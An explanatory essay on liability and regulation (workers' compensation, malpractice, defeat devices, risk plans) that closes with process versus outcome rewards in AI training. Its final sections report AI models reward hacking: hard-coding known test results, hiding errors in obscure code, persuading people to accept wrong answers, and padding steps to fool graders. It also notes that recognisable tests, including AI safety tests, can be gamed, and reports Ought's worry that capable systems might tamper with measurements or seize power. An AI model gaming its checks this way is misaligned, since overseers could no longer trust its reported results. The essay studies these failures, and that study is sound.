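Regulation and liability can also make up for each other's weaknesses. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) assumes that regulators do not know enough to set the right standard for everyone and that injurers sometimes escape paying for harm. Under those conditions, using both is generally better than using either alone. Regulation can require a minimum level of care from companies that have little to lose, while the threat of lawsuits gives wealthier ones a reason to do more.

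### Compensation for injured workers

American workers' compensation is the best-known experiment with a form of strict liability. In the nineteenth century, an injured worker had to prove that the employer had been negligent, and could lose if a fellow worker was to blame. Most states replaced this rule with workers' compensation between 1911 and 1920. Employers then had to pay for injuries at work whoever was at fault, but they covered only part of the worker's lost wages and medical costs.

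In *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989), Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi compared workplace death rates in states and industries with different levels of benefits. They estimated that without workers' compensation, the death rate would be at least a fifth higher. Employers usually insure against these payments, but a large employer's premium depends on its own record, so accidents still cost it money.

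Deaths are a good measure for this purpose because generous benefits don't distort how they are reported. Those benefits do encourage workers to report minor injuries and stay off work longer, which can make workplaces look more dangerous when they are not. But states with generous benefits may differ from others in ways that affect safety, so the estimate is less secure than one from an experiment.

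Price Fishback found the opposite in coal mines. Fatal accidents became more common after states switched to workers' compensation in the early twentieth century, according to his *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (1987). Miners worked in scattered underground rooms where supervisors seldom saw them, and companies paid them by the ton, so a miner could earn more by cutting coal than by stopping to prop up the roof. Knowing that he or his family would be better compensated for an accident, he may have been a little more willing to take the risk. The mining company now paid for more accidents, but it could do little to prevent them without putting a supervisor in every room.

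These results are compatible if the effect of liability depends on who controls the danger. A factory owner can put a guard on a machine, and James Chelius (1976) found that deaths involving machinery fell after states abandoned the negligence rule for workplace injuries. A coal miner largely controlled the safety of the room he worked in, as pedestrians partly control their own safety in Shavell's model. Few miners are likely to have knowingly risked death for compensation, but small changes in how often thousands of them checked their roofs could still have affected the death rate.

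### Malpractice and patient safety

Medicine is a good place to test negligence law, because American states have repeatedly changed what injured patients must prove and how much they can recover. Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena used these changes in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016), examining hospital records for avoidable complications, avoidable admissions and other signs of poor treatment.

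Many states once judged doctors only against others in the same area, so a doctor could defend poor care by showing that it was normal locally. When states adopted a national standard, treatment seemed to improve in places where it had been worse than average, and it did not get worse in places where the change arguably allowed doctors to do less. Limits on damages, which reduce the compensation patients can receive without changing the standard of care, had no detectable effect on quality.

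In the simple model, a large enough cut in damages should reduce care, but a small one may not, because a doctor who can avoid liability by following a clear standard will still follow it if damages fall somewhat. Insurance also shields doctors, whose premiums usually depend more on speciality and location than on their own record. Few injured patients sue, too. Russell Localio and colleagues (1991) reviewed hospital records in New York and estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence made a malpractice claim.

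Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied a setting closer to having no liability at all. Soldiers on active duty could not sue military hospitals over negligent treatment, although their families could. The hospitals spent about 5% less on patients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. This suggests that some care serves mainly to protect doctors in court, like the heavy bracing in the demolition example.

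But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals gradually became more common after states limited damages in the early 2000s. Their results are hard to reconcile with those of Frakes and Jena. The two teams studied different periods and complications, and hospitals may take years to cut back on safety after the threat of lawsuits falls. The evidence that a clearer or higher standard changes what doctors do is stronger than the evidence that larger payments make patients safer.

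### Moving danger into small firms

A company can become judgment-proof on purpose. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man was hit by a New York taxi belonging to a company that had only two cabs and the minimum insurance, $10,000 for each. The defendant William Carlton owned shares in ten such companies. The victim argued that they were really one business, but New York's highest court refused to make Carlton pay personally on the facts alleged, because the law allows people to set up companies to limit their liability.

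In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for the same behaviour across the economy. American courts were making it easier to sue over diseases such as cancer that appear years after exposure to dangerous substances. A large company could respond by leaving the most dangerous work to small firms, which might have closed by the time anyone fell ill. Ringleb and Wiggins compared industries with different levels of hazard to workers, and estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

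The number of small firms can grow for many other reasons, including new technology and the cost of union labour. Comparing more and less hazardous industries controls for causes that affect all industries equally, but not for causes that are stronger in hazardous ones. The study also counts firms, not injuries, so it cannot show that workers became less safe.

Anna Alberini and David Austin examined harm more directly by studying spills of toxic chemicals. Some states held polluters strictly liable for cleaning up hazardous waste, while others required proof of negligence. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002) and related work found signs that small firms were responsible for a larger share of spills where liability was strict. Large firms may have been handing over risky processes to firms with few assets to lose. Shavell's model predicts the same pattern even if small firms do not change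 their work, because they have less reason to take care under strict liability than under negligence. In either case, state officials who looked only at large companies would overestimate how much strict liability had improved safety.

### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

The usual remedy is to require insurance. Suppose the demolition company must insure against the full $1 million of damage, and the insurer can see whether the company braces. A fair premium is $50,000 with bracing and $100,000 without. Bracing costs $30,000, so it saves the company $20,000 overall, even if the company has few assets. The $60,000 job is no longer profitable, because bracing and insurance together cost $80,000. Compulsory insurance restores both advantages of strict liability for any company that can afford the premium.

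If the insurer cannot see the bracing, it charges $100,000 either way, so nobody braces. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $200 million in assets that must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. The insurer can check that the plant has a safety device but may be unable to judge how well the company trains its operators. With full insurance, the company may train them less than it would if its own $200 million were at risk. Paying the premium also leaves an insured company with less to lose.

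The evidence on insurance is similarly mixed. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, found that wider insurance coverage led to more deaths on American roads, presumably because insurers cannot watch people drive. Insurers can inspect fuel tanks more easily. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied petrol stations after Michigan's state fund stopped covering the cost of leaks from underground tanks. Owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for old and badly protected tanks, and the frequency of leaks fell by more than 20%.

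Governments can instead bar companies with too few assets from dangerous work. This keeps a company's own money at stake, so it avoids the problem of insurers who cannot observe how careful a company is. But it also excludes companies that ought to operate. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but causes only $100,000 on average because accidents are unlikely. A company willing to pay $100,000 for the risk should be able to run the plant, but a $2 million asset minimum might exclude it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that the best minimum is always lower than the harm the company could cause, which leaves some companies unable to pay for their worst accidents. The best level of compulsory cover may also be lower than that harm.

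Courts can also extend liability from the company that caused the accident to a parent company, contractor or lender with more money. This gives the richer party a reason to supervise the poorer one, if it can influence how the work is done. Extending liability also adds to legal costs, because victims have more parties to sue.

The government could also charge firms for risk in advance. A firm with $100,000 cannot pay for a $1 million accident, but if the chance of one is 1%, it can pay a $10,000 tax equal to the expected harm. But the government must then estimate the probability of an accident before it happens, which a court applying strict liability never has to do.

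## Factories and diesel cars: risk plans and emissions tests

Liability does little to reduce pollution from diesel cars, because someone with asthma can't trace an attack to a particular car. Governments therefore regulate most pollution in advance, and have to decide whether to judge a firm by its equipment, its planning or its emissions.

### Three rules for one pollutant

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, as Schaeffer (2025) told a congressional committee. A regulator that wants to reduce these emissions could tell carmakers what equipment to fit, which is called prescriptive regulation. The think tank AEI describes two practical devices. One adds a urea solution to the exhaust to break down the gases, and needs a tank and a pump. The other traps the gases and uses diesel fuel to clean itself, which reduces fuel economy and performance.

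A rule requiring the urea system would be easy to check, because an inspector could look for the tank. But it would stop carmakers from using the trap or inventing something better. It would also achieve nothing if owners disabled the system after buying the car, and Schaeffer describes businesses that advertise online products for doing this.

Under management-based regulation, the carmaker would have to write and follow its own plan. It would work out when its engines pollute most, for example on steep hills or when parts wear out, then choose remedies, test them and keep records. The regulator would check the plan and the records.

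Under performance-based regulation, the United States limits car emissions, tests whether cars meet the limit, and lets carmakers decide how to meet it. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) notes that Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama encouraged agencies to use this kind of regulation, which lets companies look for cheaper ways to comply.

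Coglianese and Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that the choice depends mainly on how much firms differ and how easily the regulator can measure results.

| | Firms are alike | Firms differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are easy to measure** | Prescribe equipment or set a limit | Set a limit |
| **Results are hard to measure** | Prescribe equipment | Require a risk plan |

A limit works well for mercury from power stations because instruments can measure it in the chimney. A risk plan is better suited to chemical accidents, because they are too rare for accident records to reveal much about safety and because the sites vary widely. One American rule covers more than 15,000 sites, from refineries to water treatment works.

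A firm's size also matters. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) found that small gas pipeline operators tended to prefer specific instructions because they had few technical staff to work out their own methods. Larger operators complained that such instructions were rigid.

### Volkswagen's software

American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise this test and keep emissions within the limit while it lasted. On the road, the engine switched to a mode that gave more power and better fuel economy but emitted over 40 times the permitted amount, according to Coglianese and Nash in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. Lockwood (2015), in *Why VW's 'defeat device' is different from what happened in trucking*, puts emissions at 10 to 40 times the limit.

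Volkswagen installed software that kept its diesel cars' emissions low during laboratory tests but not on the road. The law expressly banned such software, known as a defeat device, but the ban did little good while regulators looked for excess emissions mainly in the laboratory. The deception lasted nearly seven years. Any test that its subject can recognise is vulnerable to the same kind of deception, including safety tests of AI models.

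A small non-profit group exposed the gap by paying a university researcher to test two Volkswagens on the road. The cars exceeded the limit by so much that luck was an unlikely explanation, though two cars would be far too few to detect a slight difference in emissions. A carmaker can install the same software in every car of a model, so the problem could extend beyond the two tested. Regulators could have run a similar check years earlier at little cost.

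Volkswagen's share price fell sharply, its chief executive resigned, and the company faced a $14.7 billion judgment. Even a penalty of that size may not deter a company that doesn't expect regulators to catch it.

### Truck engines in the 1990s

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already seen a very similar case with the makers of diesel engines for heavy trucks. Coglianese and Nash studied it in *The Law of the Test* (2017). The EPA's laboratory test ran each engine at more than a dozen combinations of speed and turning force, then averaged the results. The manufacturers programmed their engines to do well under those conditions, but once a truck had been on the open road for a while, its computer adjusted the engine for performance and fuel economy.

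The trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides. By one estimate, this was like adding 65 million cars a year to American roads and may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths. In 1998 the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, the largest settlement the EPA had ever collected in an enforcement action. That is about $20,000 for each estimated death, although the settlement also imposed other obligations.

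The manufacturers denied installing defeat devices, and their defenders said the engines met the EPA's standards on the EPA's own test. Lockwood, a trucking journalist, also thinks their case differed from Volkswagen's. This defence has some merit, because designing an engine to do well under a regulator's chosen conditions is less plainly dishonest than programming it to detect the regulator's equipment. But such a design does just as much harm to the people who breathe the exhaust.

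The EPA wanted clean air near roads, but it measured engine emissions in a laboratory. Coglianese and Nash argue that a performance standard can only be as good as the test used to enforce it. The laboratory figure was a reasonable guide to pollution until manufacturers started designing for the test. A limit enforced this way is only partly an outcome rule, because regulators judge the test result and not the pollution on the road.

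Tests can mislead even when nobody cheats. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* describes how American regulators first tested air bags with dummies the size of an average man. Manufacturers designed bags that protected such men, but some killed children and smaller adults in minor crashes. Regulators later required dummies of several sizes. They also had to revise a standard for child-resistant medicine bottles, because adults who had trouble opening the bottles left them open.

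The 1998 settlement required manufacturers to show that their engines met the limits in use as well as in the laboratory. PEER, a campaign group, complains that the EPA had supposedly learned the need to check engines in use almost twenty years before it caught Volkswagen. The EPA had already accused Volkswagen in 1973 of using a defeat device.

Limits can still reduce pollution a great deal. *Diesel Emission Controls Work…Which Is Why They Are Under Attack* (Cooke, 2026) reports that the stricter rules adopted after the truck scandal have significantly reduced soot and nitrogen oxides from trucks. Cooke works for an advocacy group that supports those rules, but large reductions are plausible because engineers already knew how to clean diesel exhaust and the rules gave manufacturers a reason to do it.

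### New Zealand's leaky buildings

Unlike emissions rules, which contained a number and a test, New Zealand's building rules described how a building should perform and left builders to choose the materials and methods. The Regulatory Review reports that up to nearly 90,000 buildings turned out to be leaky and mouldy. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) cite an estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the resulting liability and say that earlier reviews blamed the performance-based law.

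The Transportation Research Board, drawing on a 2003 article by Peter May, says that the standards were too vague for regulators to make sure that buildings met them. The delay before defects appeared made this worse. If a rule says that walls must keep water out, an inspector who visits a new house on a dry day may see nothing wrong, and damp may not appear for years. If builders put up 100 houses a year with the same faulty wall, and the leaks take five years to show, there will be 500 faulty houses before the first complaint. Some of the builders may have closed by then, so they can't be made to pay for repairs.

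A prescriptive rule, such as one requiring a metal strip above every window, would have been easier to check in time, because an inspector could look for the strip before the builder left. But New Zealand could have kept its flexible rules and still caught some of the faults early, for instance by requiring builders to spray a sample wall with water before using a new design. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against relying on results that appear too late than against letting builders choose their methods.

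### Hazard plans in food factories

Risk plans are meant for dangers that regulators find hard to measure, such as bacteria in food. American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but a factory may have to ship fresh food before the results arrive.

In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry processors to write and follow hazard-control plans, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) imposed similar requirements on fish processors. These are called HACCP plans, short for Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A company that makes chicken soup, for example, would list what could go wrong at each stage, from delivery to packing. It might identify cooking as a critical control point, a stage where it can kill the bacteria. It would set a minimum cooking temperature, decide how often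 to check that the soup reaches it, and say what staff must do with a batch that falls short. It would also have to find out why the batch fell short and keep records for inspectors.

Minor and Parrett (2017) found fewer foodborne illnesses after hazard-control plans became compulsory. Coglianese and Crum cite this finding in *Leashes, not guardrails* and want similar rules for AI developers. Illness is the right outcome to measure, although it can also fall for other reasons, such as better refrigeration.

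Evidence on compliance is less encouraging. Coglianese and Lazer report that most processors' plans still violated the fish rules three years after they took effect. The FDA inspected each processor only once a year and usually looked at a single product. About half the time, the factory was not making that product during the visit, so the inspector could only read the records.

Meat and poultry plants had inspectors on site continuously, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in two of the largest inspection offices said reviewing every plan in their areas could take up to five more years.

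These findings can be consistent with a fall in illness. A plan can break the rules by omitting a serious hazard or only a minor detail, and even a flawed plan may lead a factory to start checking its cooking temperatures. But the compliance figures show that regulators could not assume that a factory with a plan was safe.

### Plans to use fewer toxic chemicals

Better evidence comes from state laws on toxic chemicals. Massachusetts, for example, requires factories that use large amounts of these chemicals to track where the chemicals go and write a plan to use less. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the factory does not have to carry it out, and the public cannot read it.

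Such a law can be useful because planning can reveal savings that nobody had looked for. Suppose a factory loses $50,000 of solvent a year to evaporation, and better lids would cost $10,000. A manager who has never measured the loss has no reason to buy the lids. Once the law forces her to measure it, she will probably buy them without being ordered to. But she has no financial reason to make a change that costs more than it saves, however much it would help the neighbours.

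*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) tested the effect of planning laws that 14 states adopted in the 1990s. It used records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those subject to the laws with those that were not. Plants subject to the laws had larger falls in the total weight of toxic chemicals released and were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source.

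The comparison is persuasive because it covers so many plants and several states, but states that pass such laws may differ from other states in ways that also reduce pollution. Weight is also only a rough guide to danger. A plant that replaced 1,000 pounds of a mild solvent with 100 pounds of a very poisonous one would cut its releases by 90% but might make its neighbours less safe.

The release figures also come from the plants' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of pollution prevention plans, notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant might report more pollution because it had stopped hiding some, or less because it had learned which figures attract attention. Bennear's finding that plants also took more steps to prevent pollution makes it less likely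 that the improvement came entirely from changes in reporting.

The Transportation Research Board cites Bennear's study, among others, as evidence that the effect of compulsory planning can be hard to sustain. The effect can seem to fade while the benefit continues. A factory that buys lids for its solvent tanks, for example, will pollute less in the first year and then stay at that lower level, so its releases will stop falling. It is more worrying if managers have stopped looking for improvements and file plans only because the law requires them.

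### How plans become paperwork

Cosmetic compliance means doing what a rule formally requires without reducing the risk it targets. Workers in the offshore oil industry call one version "pencil-whipping", which means producing extensive safety records that have little to do with what happens on the rig. According to the Transportation Research Board, a new planning rule may prompt managers to deal with problems they had ignored, but keeping them working at it becomes harder once they have solved the easy ones. The easiest way to produce next year's plan is then to reuse this year's with a new date.

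Managers may also have a reason to leave out the hazards that matter most. Suppose they know about a fault that would cost $200,000 to repair. If they put it in the plan, inspectors can insist on the repair. If they leave it out, there is perhaps a 5% chance that an inspector will notice and impose a $100,000 fine, an expected cost of $5,000. Coglianese and Lazer make the same point without figures. Regulators ask firms to write their own plans because firms know about hazards that outsiders cannot see, and those are the hazards firms can most easily conceal.

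Small firms may also avoid the planning requirement. The Transportation Research Board describes a study of American chemical safety plans in which some small firms moved hazardous chemicals off-site to stay below the quantity at which the requirement applied. Some of those chemicals ended up in unsafe storage, so the requirement increased the danger it was meant to reduce.

One remedy is to have experts examine the plans before work starts. British and Norwegian offshore regulators do this, and then make extended visits or place staff in operators' operations centres to check that the operators follow the plans. This requires many specialists. American offshore regulators, by contrast, carry out more than 20,000 inspections a year, and their inspectors often visit several facilities in a day with a standard checklist. American rules also require outside audits of offshore safety plans, but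 a firm usually chooses and pays its auditor, who may not want to lose a client by finding too much wrong.

Regulators disagree about how much detail to demand. The American pipeline regulator has been making its planning rules more specific, because some operators performed poorly or did not know what it expected. The British and Norwegian regulators have kept theirs general, because they think operators will stop taking responsibility for safety if officials tell them exactly what to do. Comparing results can't easily settle the disagreement, because major accidents are rare and many offshore companies work in several countries. An American rule may require plans that a company had already written for the British regulator.

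### Inspectors in the workplace

Coglianese and Lazer note that the right number of visits depends on what an inspector needs to see. An annual visit is enough to check whether a fish processor has installed a refrigerator, but it reveals little about whether staff keep the work surfaces clean, because they can clean up when the inspector arrives.

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors usually visit workplaces where they expect trouble. Suppose a factory averages ten injuries a year but has fifteen in one unlucky year. Inspectors visit, and the next year it has ten again. The visit will seem to have prevented a third of the injuries, even if it changed nothing. Comparing inspected factories with others can also mislead, since the inspected ones may have been more dangerous to begin with.

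Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) avoided both problems by studying randomised workplace inspections in California, and found that the inspections reduced injuries. This is unusually good evidence that checking on site makes workplaces safer, not just better documented. The study did not compare enforcing equipment rules, limits and risk plans, so it does not show which of these does the most good.

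Computers can do some of the document checking. Gray, Shadbegian and Wolverton (2026), in *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance*, studied the first American programme that required facilities to report their wastewater discharges online and audited the reports automatically. The reports became significantly more complete. This should help regulators notice missing figures and decide where to send inspectors. But a complete report can still be false, and someone may have to sample the wastewater to find out.

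## AI models trained on reasoning steps or on final answers

The developer of an AI model can check far more of the model's work than an inspector can check of a factory's. During training, a model attempts a huge number of problems, usually writing out its reasoning, and a computer can score every attempt. The developer has to decide whether to score the reasoning, the answer or both.

Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program gives each attempt a score called a reward, and the training software adjusts the numbers inside the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. After many rounds, the model tends to produce whatever earned reward, even if the developer wanted something else.

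### One solution, two scores

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer:

R = 1 if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is not

A process reward adds up a score r for each of the n steps:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Suppose Ana buys 3 notebooks at $4 each and 2 pens at $2 each, and the model has to work out what she spends. It writes three steps:

1. The notebooks cost 3 × 4 = $12.
2. The pens cost 2 + 2 = $4, adding the number of pens to the price.
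3. The total is 12 + 4 = $16.

The second step adds when it should multiply, but the answer is still right because 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2. The outcome reward is 1, the highest possible, so training makes the faulty method more likely. If each correct step scores 1, the process reward is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 out of a possible 3, and the developer can see which step was wrong.

Outcome rewards need only an answer key, but a model learns nothing from them when every attempt fails. A common training method compares each attempt with the average of its group, so it cannot favor any attempt when all the scores are the same. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem and tries eight times, there is a 66% chance that all eight attempts fail. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that a small model initially failed every attempt on 83% of the problems in one difficult set. Process rewards could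 still favor the failed attempts with better reasoning steps.

### The first comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on grade-school problems much like Ana's. Models trained on final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, compared with 22.3% for models trained to imitate people's worked solutions. The reasoning differed more. People checked the steps in solutions that had reached the right answer and found mistakes in 12.4% of those from the best model trained only on final answers, compared with 3.8% of those from a model trained with step scores.

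These figures are averages over checkers who often disagreed. The rates are 2.1% and 0.5% if only mistakes that both checkers found are counted, and 22.8% and 7.1% if mistakes that either found are counted. Step scores do better by either count, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Uesato and colleagues also trained graders, separate models that score solutions. One kind learned only from whether final answers were correct, yet its scores agreed more closely with people's judgments of the steps than with the correctness of the answers. Using this grader's scores to train a model reduced reasoning mistakes to 5.5%. A grader can therefore learn something about steps from final answers, at least on simple problems.

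Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used harder, competition-style maths problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They paid people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and trained one grader on these labels and another on final answers. A model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and each grader picked the one it rated highest. The grader trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems. The grader trained on final answers did so for 72.4%, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

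The step-trained grader estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. If it gave Ana's three steps 99%, 5% and 99%, her solution would score about 5%, so one low probability is enough to give a solution a low score.

The two graders had learned from different solutions, which made the comparison unfair. Lightman and colleagues repeated it with smaller models, training both graders on the same solutions, and the step-trained grader still did better. The answer-trained grader improved noticeably when they stopped training it to approve right answers reached by wrong reasoning, but it remained worse than the step-trained grader.

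The researchers used these graders only to choose among finished solutions. Using them to train the model that wrote the solutions would have been a harder test. A grader that makes occasional mistakes can still choose well, but training a model to score well with it changes the solutions, and the changes that earn the most reward may be those that exploit the grader's mistakes.

### DeepSeek's return to answers

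In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained mainly with outcome rewards. Simple programs checked its maths answers against an answer key and ran its code against tests. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model on general release, so process rewards were evidently not necessary for strong results in maths and coding.

DeepSeek tried process rewards but gave them up. It found that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check. Automatic labels were unreliable, and people could not label enough steps by hand. A model trained against a learned grader would also find ways to exploit it, and retraining the grader took more resources and complicated the process.

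Outcome rewards can also correct some bad reasoning, given enough varied problems. Adding the number of pens to the price gives the right total for two pens at $2 but the wrong total at any other price, so a model that regularly used this method would lose reward. Liu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that training with outcome rewards can be as efficient as training with process rewards if the training attempts cover enough possibilities. But a bad habit that rarely changes the answer would remain, and it might matter in a task where the answer is harder to check.

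Liu and colleagues conclude that graders trained on reasoning steps are often better for choosing among solutions, but that their value in reinforcement learning is still disputed. They are unsure whether the poor results reflect a basic limitation or bad implementation. There is a similar doubt about the forecasting tournament, because its process score may have been a poor measure of good reasoning.

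### Where step scores come from

A process reward model is a grader that scores steps. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe three ways to get the labels used to train one. People can check each step, which gives the most reliable labels but costs the most. Software can check the steps, for example by running code or using a formal proof checker. Or people can label a few examples and let software label the rest, with a person checking cases where the software's confidence is low.

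Software can save work by looking only for the first mistake. In a 16-step solution, it can test whether the first eight steps are sound, then keep halving the section that contains the first mistake. This takes about four tests instead of up to 16.

But "sound" can mean different things. Liu and colleagues distinguish graders that judge whether a step is correct from those that judge whether it is likely to lead to the right answer. Software can label steps in the second way by having a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Ana's second step would score very well on this test, because the pens do cost $4 and nearly every continuation would reach $16. A process reward made this way is an outcome reward divided among the steps, and it can miss the mistakes that process rewards are supposed to catch.

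Some graders output only a score, while others write a critique first. In the direct comparisons that Liu and colleagues collected, graders that wrote critiques usually picked better solutions, but they take more computing time.

### Paying for an answer only if every step is right

One way to combine the two rewards is to pay for a correct answer only when all the steps are correct too. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this in December 2025. Under their strict rule, Ana's solution earns nothing. They also tried mixtures such as

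R = 0.2 × (outcome reward) + 0.8 × (share of steps that are correct)

which gives Ana's solution 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ⅔, or about 0.73.

To check every step automatically, the researchers generated artificial arithmetic problems from diagrams showing how each quantity depended on the others. The models first learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations, then practised on problems with 11 to 14 under the different rewards. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, rewarding the steps as well as the outcome improved first-attempt success by 4–5% over rewarding the outcome alone. The strict rule also did well, and models trained with step checks made fewer structural errors in their reasoning.

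The test favoured process rewards, because Zhang and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if both the steps and the answer were right. A model trained on answers alone was not rewarded for getting the steps right. The models also had only 100 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is very small. The experiment is good evidence that accurate step checks improve reasoning, but its checker compared each step with a known solution, which developers rarely have for the problems people most want solved.

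### More right answers, less valid reasoning

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, July 2026) is a small comparison that seems at first to favour process rewards more strongly. The researchers trained a 500-million-parameter model on grade-school maths under several rewards. They tested its answers on 1,319 questions and examined its reasoning on 45 of them.

| Reward | Correct answers | Valid reasoning | Average difference from the reference number of steps |
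|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 |
| Answers only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |
| 90% steps, 10% answers | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |

Rewarding steps produced the most correct answers, ten points more than rewarding answers. The paper's abstract says that rewarding steps also produced more valid steps, but the paper's figures show the opposite. Only 10 of the 45 solutions from the steps-only model had valid reasoning, meaning no contradictions or unsupported jumps. The model's long solutions repeated themselves or digressed before returning to the right calculation.

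The way the researchers scored steps may explain this. Their program gave credit for each calculation that matched one in a reference solution and penalized solutions more than one and a half times as long as the reference. It did not check whether the steps fitted together, so a solution could contradict itself without losing credit. A check that compares only numbers would also pass Ana's second step, because it produces the expected 4. Adding a small reward for the answer seems to have kept the reasoning coherent. But the model trained with the opposite mixture, 10% steps and 90% answers, got only 49.3% of the answers right, fewer than the model rewarded for answers alone.

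Palandye and colleagues trained the model only once under each reward and warn that their figures are only indicative. The ten-point gap is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, since there were 1,319 of them, but another training run could have given a different result. The results for reasoning are even less certain because they come from just 45 questions.

### How models exploit each reward

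Gaming in AI training is called reward hacking. A model earns a higher reward without getting better at the intended task. Under outcome rewards, the model usually does this by taking a shortcut to the right answer. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, and training reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. If a coding task has three known tests, a program can pass just by storing the three expected results. Liu and colleagues cite research in which models cheated on known tests and wrote obscure code that hid the errors.

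The same thing can happen when a person checks the answer. In another study they cite, training on human approval made models more persuasive, and people accepted wrong answers more often. An outcome reward works only as well as the check on the outcome, as with emissions limits and laboratory tests.

Process rewards encourage reasoning that the grader scores highly. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a model can raise Ana's score from 2 to 3 by adding the true but useless step "1 + 1 = 2", and so match a perfect three-step solution. Averaging the scores also rewards the extra step, which raises the average from 67% to 75%. Multiplying them removes the benefit of padding but favours solutions with very few steps. If the grader is 95% confident in every step, ten steps score 60% and two steps score 90%. Liu and colleagues report that models learned to add needless steps in some studies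 and to leave out nearly all steps in others. One remedy they describe is to give most weight to the worst step, so that good steps cannot make up for a bad one.

To track reward hacking during training, Agrawal and colleagues rewarded models only for the product of a grader's step scores and recorded how often the answers were right. On a set of hard problems, the step scores rose quickly while accuracy stayed almost flat. In one example, the model wrote neat numbered steps and restated the question at length, but got the wrong answer. The training grader scored this model's reasoning 0.51 on average, while a different grader gave it 0.03. The model had therefore learned to score well with the training grader rather than to reason better.

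The damage depended on the size of the model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 31% of grade-school problems, compared with 71% for one trained on answers. With 7 billion parameters, both solved about 92%. The larger model may already have been good enough at these problems to earn high step scores by solving them correctly. If so, this training could still do damage on harder problems.

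Agrawal and colleagues propose training on final answers when some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail, and on step scores only when every attempt fails, because final answers then give no signal. Their small model improved from 15% to 28% on one set of competition problems, but hardly at all on grade-school ones. For the larger model, they report an average relative gain of 12% across six tests, but about 70% of that comes from one extra correct answer on a 30-question exam. The method seems sensible, but there is little evidence that it works in larger models.

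### Ought's case for supervising process

Maths problems have answers that a computer can check, but many important questions do not. In a 2022 post, Ought, a non-profit AI research lab, argued that developers should judge AI systems by their process wherever possible. Developers would divide large tasks into small ones that people understand, and check the work on each. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, for example, a system would search for studies, discard those that were badly designed or studied people very unlike that person, and summarise the rest.

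Ought first argues in the post that supervising process works when results arrive late or never. Developers can't train a model to predict a policy's effects over 30 years by waiting to see whether its predictions were right. If they can train only on quick results, AI will get better at holding people's attention or persuading them in a short conversation, and will fall behind at long-range planning. Ought points out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, even though they hadn't launched dozens like it.

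The second part is that a system judged only by its process has no outcome measure to game. For a system trained to make results look good, tampering with the measurements may eventually be easier than improving the results. Ought feared that very capable systems might corrupt institutions or even seize power to tamper with the measurements.

One commenter on Ought's post doubted that developers would keep supervising process, because they could nearly always improve a system's measured performance by training all its parts together on the final result. The commenter thought cost was a more likely reason to keep the parts separate, since a company could reuse the same vision system in many different robots. Ought had conceded that training on results had repeatedly beaten more structured methods in image recognition and language.

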